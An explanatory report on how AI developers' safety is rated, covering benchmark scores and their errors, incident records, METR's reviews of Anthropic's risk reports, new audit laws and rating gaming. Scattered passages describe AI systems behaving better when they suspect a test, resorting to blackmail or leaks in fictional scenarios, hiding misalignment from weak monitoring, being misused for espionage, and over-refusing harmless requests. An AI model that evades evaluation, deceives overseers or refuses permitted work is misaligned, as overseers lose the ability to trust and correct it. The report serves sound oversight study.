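Z.ai's model has the best AIR-Bench score, 0.94, but the Index's reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment. The two results are compatible because AIR-Bench measures how the released model behaves, while the reviewers graded the company's own risk testing.

A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.0 on AIR-Bench but be useless. Z.ai's model probably refuses many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since it scored only 0.46 on XSTest, where the next-lowest score was 0.75.

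Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found this trade-off across many models. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers also looked for the underlying traits that explain why models score differently on eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models with complete results. A single "safety" trait explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three traits explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles what they call contextual harm. Strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

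An average safety score depends heavily on which tests go into it. AIR-Bench rewards only refusal, and three of HELM Safety's five tests mostly do the same.

Strictness doesn't fully explain Z.ai's results, though, because a model can be strict about one kind of dangerous request and lax about another. Z.ai's model had the lowest score of the eight on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of blunt requests about things like violence and self-harm. It also scored 98.4 on the dashboard's virology test, where 100 is the worst possible score.

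### The correlation between AIR-Bench and the Index

The table below ranks the eight companies on AIR-Bench and on the overall Index score, with the squared differences needed for a rank correlation. Companies with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Company | Rank in Index | Rank on AIR-Bench | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
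| Google DeepMind | 3 | 6.5 | 12.25 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| xAI | 6 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 34) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 204/504 ≈ 0.59

after a small correction for ties. With eight companies, a correlation needs to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so these data are compatible with almost no relationship and with a very strong one.

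The two rankings aren't independent either, because the Index uses AIR-Bench as one of nine indicators in its current harms domain, which is one of six domains. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, AIR-Bench would make up only 1/54 of the overall score, but any overlap raises the correlation. The correlations for the other collections are 0.66 (HELM Safety), 0.74 (TrustLLM) and 0.79 (the dashboard). Only the dashboard's is clearly above the threshold, and testing four correlations makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance.

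Such small samples can be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first compared seven models on two benchmarks for AI agents. One measured how well a model recognizes harmless actions by an agent, and the other how far it avoids carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation between the scores was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

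### Errors in the scores

Test scores can be wrong too, although they look more objective than a reviewer's grade. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a HELM Safety average of 0.87 in the Index's evidence file. Its five scores there are 0.87, 0.93, 0.94, 0.75 and, on BBQ, 0.00, which average 0.70. The published figure leaves out BBQ, although every other company's average includes it.

The zero is probably wrong. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about a third of them right. A capable model that gets none right has most likely answered in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Leaving the zero out may therefore have been sensible, but the file includes no note about it. Mistral's average, however, still includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below chance. Without that score, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67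 to about 0.81, level with DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Formatting has affected results in other tests too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own rankings of models with Stanford's. The average correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks where small differences in format affected the scoring, compared with 0.74 on the other ten.

Gemini's AIR-Bench result also contains an error. Its average is given as 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than all the scores it averages. Any value between 0.81 and 0.85 would put Google DeepMind fifth instead of tied with xAI for sixth, and would raise the correlation with the Index from 0.59 to 0.72, which is still not significant.

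The dashboard also has no jailbreak test result for Alibaba Cloud, so the company's 56.3 is an average of five tests. Other companies' results on the jailbreak test range from 41.5 to 90.9. Alibaba Cloud would rank fourth on the dashboard with a result of 41.5 and seventh with 90.9.

The file also wrongly describes the virology test as measuring how often a model refuses, which implies that higher scores are better when they are worse. A reviewer who relied on this description would think that Mistral and DeepSeek, which each scored 100, had done perfectly, but 100 is the worst possible score.

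These mistakes may not have affected any grade, because reviewers chose their own weights and could see most of the underlying scores. Outsiders can find the mistakes only because the Institute published the whole table. Similar mistakes may recur because the raters rely on tests that other people maintain. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software behind two of the four collections entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, the day after the Institute collected those scores.

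### Safety tests that partly measure ability

Some safety benchmarks may largely measure how capable a model is, in which case a developer could improve its safety scores just by training a bigger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* on a few dozen models of that time. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

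The correlation between safety scores and model capability varied by test. It was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognize ordinary moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Both are higher than the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.68. But more capable models tended to be worse at avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (−0.67).

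BBQ scores had a correlation with capability of 0.77 when the text contained enough information to answer, and −0.37 when it didn't and the right response was to say so. HELM Safety reports BBQ accuracy, and Desai and colleagues later found, using 53 models, that this measure agrees more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and then asks who is strong. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

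Later studies of how models act, rather than what they know, found a weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little relationship between models' tendency to take unsafe actions and their standing on a popular leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was among the worst. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between knowledge and safe behavior weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was slightly positive in the smaller sample and 0.34 in the larger one.

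The 2024 concern still applies to tests that resemble exams, while tests of behavior show no consistent pattern. This matters more for judging a developer than for choosing a product, because a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer to use even if its developer did no safety work to achieve that.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard is meant to avoid the problem by using tests that correlate weakly with capability, but it may not fully succeed. One of its six tests compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on very hard questions. A model that always reports 90% confidence is off by 80 points if it gets 10% of the answers right, but by only 40 points if it gets half right. Its score improves even though its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Ren and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and a similar measure, but they used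 easier questions.

A benchmark's scoring method also affects how models rank. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings were more similar between benchmarks that shared a scoring format than between benchmarks said to measure the same thing. The effect was strongest for benchmarks scored by another AI model, as four of HELM Safety's five tests are.

### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its test behavior is a weaker guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

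Statistical tests can detect some models that change their behavior when they are being evaluated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be extremely cautious, in some runs only on certain questions. They then looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. This method caught at least 80% of the cases in which the caution was limited to certain questions, but it also wrongly flagged about 10% of normal models. It can miss a model that is equally cautious on every question, and detecting such a model requires earlier results for comparison. The models in this experiment were following instructions, and a model that changed its behavior without being told to might be harder to catch.

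### How incidents get into the record

Records of real harm avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they depend on people noticing and reporting the harm. Stanford HAI describes two large collections with very different totals. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each case, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in several languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. The AI Incident Database has better records, but they lean toward English-language media and prominent cases. A rise in either count could come from more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

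The Index has its own list of incidents for each company. These examples came to light in quite different ways:

| Company | Incident or allegation | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers used its coding tool to attack about 30 targets | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths | Families sued |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini drove a man to suicide | His father sued |
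| Meta | Minors could use romantic and sexual chatbots | A court unsealed filings in a state's lawsuit |
| xAI | Grok produced millions of sexualized images | Users posted images on X and researchers counted them |
| DeepSeek | A database with over a million records was open to anyone | A security company found it |
| Z.ai | A chatbot collected more data than users had agreed to | A Chinese government center named it |
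| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 code repositories | The hackers threatened to leak them |

Anthropic's entry concerns suspicious activity that the company noticed in September 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude Code tool for espionage, and said the group had succeeded against a small number of targets. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims and published a report, which critics said lacked the technical detail that other defenders needed. As with Alibaba's crypto-mining agent, a company that had missed the activity or kept quiet about it would have a cleaner record.

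The number of users matters even more. Suppose that every company's chatbot causes ten serious incidents a year per billion users. A company with a billion users should expect ten incidents a year, and one with 10 million should expect 0.1. The smaller company therefore has about a 90% chance of a year without any. Even if its chatbot caused incidents at ten times that rate, it would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of a clean record. A clean record for a little-used model is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

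Raters also have to decide which developer an incident should count against. Google DeepMind's record includes five lawsuits over chatbots made by Character.AI. The families who sued argued that Google had supplied money, staff and technology, while Google said Character.AI was a separate company that managed its own models. Google DeepMind has six lawsuits over chatbots if those cases count and one if they don't. Meta's record includes a $375 million jury verdict for misleading consumers about child safety, but this is weak evidence about how Meta develops AI, because the verdict concerned its platforms in general and Meta had asked the judge to keep AI chatbots out of the trial.

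### What a crash rate has that an incident count lacks

Waymo's driverless cars have a much better safety record to study. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). In other words,

(Waymo's injury crashes / Waymo's miles) / (human drivers' injury crashes / their miles) ≈ 0.18.

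Dividing by miles keeps a growing fleet from looking more dangerous just because it drives more. The human baseline shows whether the rate is good or bad. The figure still comes from Waymo, but an injury crash happens at a specific place and time, and someone outside the company usually knows about it.

AI developers could in principle publish the number of serious harms per million conversations, but a baseline for comparison would be much harder to establish. Among a billion users, some will harm themselves after talking to a chatbot even if it had no influence on them. Researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots harm themselves, and they would need access to private conversations to judge what the chatbot contributed. Families' lawsuits can expose serious failures, but they can't provide that baseline.

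Some incidents are serious enough to judge without knowing what share of a model's outputs were harmful. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok made about three million sexualized images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. No plausible number of harmless images would make that acceptable. xAI's model still ranks third on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, ahead of Google DeepMind's. The dashboard's tests use text, so they couldn't have detected this problem.

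A good injury crash rate can also miss safety problems. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these events wouldn't count as injury crashes.

### What results reveal about the developer

Test scores partly reflect the companies that make the models. Wang and colleagues compared models from seven developers after adjusting for the models' knowledge. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. These estimates rest on only a few models per company, but they suggest that developers' choices in training and safeguards affect the scores. A good score is therefore some evidence that a company has worked on the behavior tested, but very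 little evidence about how it looks for new dangers or about models it uses internally and hasn't released.

A company's response to an incident is usually more informative than the number of incidents recorded against it. DeepSeek's exposed database was no longer public within about half an hour of a warning from Wiz, the security company that found it, though DeepSeek never replied. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 12 OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, and the suspect opened another account. After the shooting, the company apologized and loosened its rules for contacting the police. When Grok's images spread in January 2026, xAI first blamed users. Eleven days later it announced technical limits on editing pictures of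 real people, but investigators found that the separate Grok app could still make such images.

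## Reviews by outsiders with access to a company's internal evidence

Test scores and incident records leave out most of what a company knows about its own models, but a few outsiders now get to see some of it. METR, the research group that keeps the list of safety frameworks, also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. For a review published in October 2026, METR read the internal version of one report, so it could compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had held back, which raters can almost never do.

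### What METR read and what it concluded

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. On misalignment, Anthropic argues from eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it already knows about will probably do little harm. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 15, 2026.

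METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) at Anthropic's request. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

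*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, also reports that some later incidents involved a kind of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely. This made METR doubt the argument as a whole. METR also wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

The internal version included past examples of worrying model behavior and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

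### What the comparison means for ratings

A rater with only the public report could have reached METR's overall conclusion that the risk was low, but would probably have attributed too much of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards.

If strong safeguards keep the risk from a company's models low, it may stay low when the next model arrives. But if the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that conclusion could be out of date by the next release. METR's review appeared 97 days after the date it covered, which is a long time in this industry.

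The reason also affects what the company deserves credit for. A developer doesn't earn a good safety grade just because its models can't yet do much damage. A rating of conduct should give Anthropic credit for its safeguards, which looked worse to reviewers who saw the internal evidence.

One case can't establish how much safer public documents make companies look than they are in general. But there is reason to expect this bias even when a company is honest, because an account of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it. The company therefore has a legitimate motive to withhold the examples that make it look worst. Raters should assume that a redacted safety report is somewhat too favorable, without accusing anyone of bad faith.

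Access also lets outside reviewers find flaws in the evidence behind a company's conclusions. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) examined the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A rater that gave a point for publishing a risk assessment would have missed these problems.

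### How much assurance each kind of review gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checking that could withstand attempts at deception. The auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Trust in the company | Feasible now? | What a rater could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy | Yes | The company's claims fit the evidence it chose to supply |
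| 2 | Still heavy, with more checking | Yes | The claims also held up where the auditor could check them |
| 3 | Much less | No | Serious errors or omissions are unlikely |
| 4 | Very little | No | The company isn't seriously deceiving the auditor |

METR's October review belongs at the bottom of this scale because the reviewers worked from one document that Anthropic had written. They could judge whether its argument was sound but not whether every fact in it was true. A favorable opinion at this level could be wrong if the company left something out, but an unfavorable one is harder to dismiss because the company had the chance to supply better evidence.

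METR has examined Anthropic's models with both less and more access than this. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5, mostly by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did so well that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

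METR received much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters to anyone who scores companies' promises, because outsiders normally have to rely on the company's word about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

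### Who chooses the questions and who may publish

Anthropic wrote the report that METR reviewed in October, so it chose which claims METR would review. A company in that position can get a good review by making modest claims or avoiding awkward subjects. Reviewers can look beyond the company's claims, and METR did point out a danger that the report omitted, but it is easier to check an argument than to notice everything missing from it.

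Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that checking companies' claims is the wrong priority for now. She thinks the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have investigators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. This would also help raters, who could ask the same questions about every company instead of judging each one on the case it chose to make.

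Control over publication has changed quickly. In October, Anthropic could veto METR's review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led only to minor wording changes and a better method. This is reassuring about that review but is weaker evidence about reviews in general, because a company with a veto also determines which reviews the public can read. If a company allowed nine favorable reviews and blocked one damning one, its published record would contain only the favorable reviews.

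Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more open arrangement that gives METR staff access similar to employees'. Six of them have company equipment and desks. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require METR to remove certain predefined kinds of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may still say how much access it had.

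Other evaluators have less freedom. 春夏冬 describes three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator sees and must approve publication. In the middle tier, evaluators see more, may publish without approval, and may say whether they think Anthropic's deletions were justified. The top tier adds METR's near-employee access. A rater should record the tier along with the findings, since an uncritical report from the lowest tier is much weaker evidence than one from the highest.

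Even generous publication terms can leave readers with little evidence to examine. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

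### Who pays, and whether METR is independent

Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its current arrangements fit that definition to different degrees. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and test its safeguards. 春夏冬 reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but a partnership of that size gives it a commercial reason to avoid a damaging report.

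Anthropic says the funding should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source is available yet. It is discussing trials in which nonprofits such as METR would use their own funds, and it aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. An appendix by Brundage and colleagues covers both the risks of letting the audited company pay and the alternatives. A pooled fund would remove the most direct pressure on auditors only if the company also stopped choosing its auditor.

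The Summer 2026 Index suggests that raters still know little about these relationships. Its file names some outside testers, but its entry for independent review of safety evaluations is "Not Mentioned" for every company. By then, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February report and, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier report on sabotage by AI models. Both reviews concerned Opus 4.6, while the Index assessed Opus 4.7, which may explain Anthropic's entry. If so, the entry is technically correct but omits one of the more useful facts about the company.

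Social ties, like money, can compromise a reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants in an audit. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

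Reviewers' lack of authority to halt a release matters less for ratings than for regulation, because a rater needs them to be truthful. But if Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

METR's record doesn't settle whether its reviews are independent. Its reviewers have said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that its safeguards deserved less credit and that it may have passed a warning threshold, all of which an auditor unwilling to challenge the company would be reluctant to publish. But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk in May, October and November. So did SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviewed the chemical and biological risks from Opus 4.6 and published the result in July. The risk may have been low each time, but reviewers who were willing to criticize the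 reasoning and never the conclusion would have left the same record. Readers will only be able to distinguish these explanations when a company claims that a risk is low and it isn't.

To address the problem of friendly auditors, Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can tell which of them are competent and tough. She accepts that they can't publish everything. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, for instance, has an appendix on methods but doesn't include the prompts. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. That can't be true of the November assessment, which is missing most of its best evidence.

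### Audits by law and by agreement

Until now, companies have given outside reviewers access to internal evidence only when they wanted to. Three new measures will produce more evidence, but they differ in how much of it the public will see.

| Measure | Date | What companies must or have agreed to do | What a rater could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls | The auditor's name, if published; the plan |
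| White House accord | January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to hold a board committee review | Little, unless the company publishes the standards or the review |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The framework; incidents and fines that become public |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Whether the audit took place; any published findings |

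Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. They agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That phrase doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

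In January 2027, a rater will be able to ask each signatory who its auditor is, what the contract's terms are and whether the auditor has the right to publish. A company that answers all three questions will have given much better evidence than one that only says it met the deadline. These questions would help with only about half of the nine companies in the Index, because Mistral and the Chinese companies haven't signed the accord.

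New York's law will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Like California's SB 53, the law will give raters more frameworks to read, but these are promises. The incident reports would be more informative about conduct, and the 72-hour limit gives a company little time to shape its account. However, raters can use the reports made to the state only if someone publishes them.

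The Illinois law comes closest to what raters need. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A company that expects an audit every year has a reason to behave better in the meantime, as the village officials in Indonesia did. Annual audits would also give raters results to compare over time. The first audits won't arrive until 2028, and their value to raters will depend on who chooses the auditors, what standard the auditors apply and how much of their findings becomes public. The audits won't help raters rank companies if the only published result is that every company passed.

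### Cost, secrecy and a sample of one

Thorough reviews take a lot of work. SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material for its review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. At that pace, a single team would need four and a half years to complete three such reviews for each of the nine companies in the Index (27 reviews at two months each), and by then the models it was reporting on would no longer be in use.

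For the largest developers, a shortage of qualified reviewers is a bigger obstacle than money. Even $1 billion over five years, which pays for much more than audits, is about 1.2% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. At a conference session covered by EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess. Raters could get more from the available experts by asking for a short review of one important claim at every company rather than a deep review of a single company.

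Secrecy is harder to overcome, because some of it is justified. A public description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and details of training could help a competitor. Giving a few outsiders access and letting them publish their conclusions is a sensible compromise, but it turns part of the evidence back into expert opinion. A reader who can't see the facts behind METR's conclusion is relying on METR's perception of Anthropic, though a perception based on internal documents is far better evidence than one based on the news.

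Anthropic also can't be assumed to be typical. It has repeatedly given METR internal access and invited other companies to do the same, so its public documents may be more candid than its competitors', or its internal ones better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that no company removed anything important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The pilot and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack show that other developers will accept outside scrutiny, at least sometimes.

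But the reviews are still too uneven to use for ranking companies. Solaiman warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and the amount of access varies as well. If a rater deducted points from Anthropic because METR found a weak safeguard, but deducted nothing from a competitor that had never allowed a review, the competitor would benefit from its secrecy and Anthropic would have a reason to stop inviting reviewers. A fairer rating would report reviewers' findings separately from how much access they had, and would treat companies that nobody has reviewed as unknown.

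## How a company can raise its rating without becoming safer

A company that keeps reviewers away to protect its score is gaming the rating, because it gets a better result without becoming safer. The fullest record of the many other ways to game a rating comes from Doing Business, a World Bank ranking of countries that the Bank ended in 2021 after its staff had altered the data.

### Rules on paper and the experience of firms

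The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company. The Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and other experts how long a hypothetical company that followed every rule would take to do things like get a construction permit. Using nearly the same hypothetical company everywhere made countries easier to compare, but the answers didn't show what happened to real companies.

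The Bank collected that information in separate surveys of firms. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the two sources on three procedures and found that the legally required times did not summarize firms' experience "even modestly well". In India in 2014, for example, a construction permit should have taken about 180 days under the rules. Firms that got one reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging from one day to 365, according to *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019). That paper attributes such gaps to "deals", in which a firm's connections, bribes or hired fixers matter more than the formal procedure. An earlier study of Africa, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), found that the gap between rules and practice grew as the rules became more burdensome.

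Both sets of figures can be accurate because they measure different things. But a government could rise in the ranking by cutting the official process from 180 days to 60 without helping the average firm, which already waited only 33 days.

Some governments seem to have taken advantage of this. In *Doing Business*, an outside review the Bank commissioned, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) describe reports of countries adjusting minor technicalities to improve their rank with little effort. They also say that some countries may have made constructive reforms, but they don't estimate how common either response was. There was little evidence that the scored reforms helped. The Bank cited papers to support nine of its indicators, but only one of those papers checked whether a change in the indicator was associated with a change in the outcome.

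A country could also move in the ranking without doing much. India rose from 130th to 100th in 2017, but Kar and colleagues note that the rise is much smaller under a consistent method.

### How staff changed the data

In October 2017, the draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but similar countries had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital.

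*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, reconstructs what happened next. Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to try adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th, but leaders rejected this for political reasons. Staff then considered using only the better of China's two scored cities, but applying the same rule elsewhere would have raised other countries too. Finally, they looked for individual data points that were reasonably open to question. One was the treatment of a Chinese lending law on which experts disagreed. Because the law was unique to China, giving more credit for it affected no other country. Three such changes added less than one point to China's score and put it back at 78th.

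The investigators said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had been directly involved. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her role (Fox Business, *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*). The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly. For the 2020 edition, staff also altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries.

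In the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), nine of the 15 team members interviewed reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had manipulated data. They hadn't reported it earlier because they feared retaliation. The Bank already required three layers of staff to review the data, but five of the nine irregularities that staff eventually reported had gone through that review. An indicator that gave the Bank a point for having a review process would have missed the problem.

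The World Bank (2021) discontinued the ranking on September 16, 2021.

### What the Bank did differently the second time

The replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), scores each of ten topics on three "pillars". According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, these are a country's rules, its public services, and how efficiently things work in practice. Experts supply the information for the first two, and firms supply it for the third through surveys. To limit government influence, the Bank consults only private-sector experts unless only officials know the answer, according to its *Business Ready Q&A*.

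The World Bank's *Business Ready 2024* scores rules and public services as separate pillars, and it found that most economies scored lower on public services than on rules. But a topic's score is the average of its three pillars, so a government that gains 30 points on rules alone gains 10 points on the topic. Readers have to look at the pillar scores to see that practice hasn't changed.

Measures of practice can also be hard to interpret. Kar and colleagues found that most firms got building permits quickly both in well-run Malaysia and in Sudan, which they class as a failing state. A short wait can mean that officials work efficiently or that nobody checks the plans.

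An AI rater could copy the basic design by publishing separate scores for a company's promises, its current staff and systems, and what outsiders find when they examine its work. A single combined score is risky because of the ways companies can game AI ratings.

### Writing promises for the rater

SaferAI's published criteria and suggestions for improvement give companies a list of sentences to add to their safety frameworks. Because SaferAI scores only the text, a company could add those sentences and score much higher without changing anything it does.

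Companies could game their ratings in this way, but no one has shown that they do. If a company revises its framework to match the rubric more closely, the framework looks the same whether or not the company intends to follow it.

Copying well-worded rules can also reduce compliance. Kar and colleagues found that, in countries with very weak governments, stricter rules were associated with less compliance. They suggest that officials come under pressure to ignore demands they can't enforce. A small AI company that adopts a large competitor's framework without the staff to carry it out could have the same problem.

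One defense is for a rater to give half the marks when a company publishes a promise and the other half when there is evidence that the company has acted on it. Laws like California's also make empty promises riskier for companies, at least in the documents they cover.

A rating that counts broken promises gives companies a reason to make promises too vague to break. Vague wording is common in frameworks, as with xAI's statement that it "may" notify the police, and some companies have rewritten pledges before they applied. The motive for the vagueness is not documented. Companies facing uncertain risks have honest reasons to keep their options open, and their lawyers would probably recommend "may" even if nobody published ratings.

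Before scoring a promise, a rater can write down what observation would show that the company had broken it. "We may notify the police" should earn nothing because no observation could show that, unlike with "We will notify the police within 24 hours."

### Choosing what to disclose

Indicators that rely on system cards are open to selective disclosure. Suppose a model fails three of ten safety tests. The company could publish all ten results and show a 70% pass rate, or publish only the seven passes and show 100%. Either way, it would get the same credit on a yes-or-no indicator for publishing test results.

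Meta and Amazon left out some test results, and Anthropic left out examples of how its monitoring had performed. These omissions don't establish that any of the companies was trying to improve its rating.

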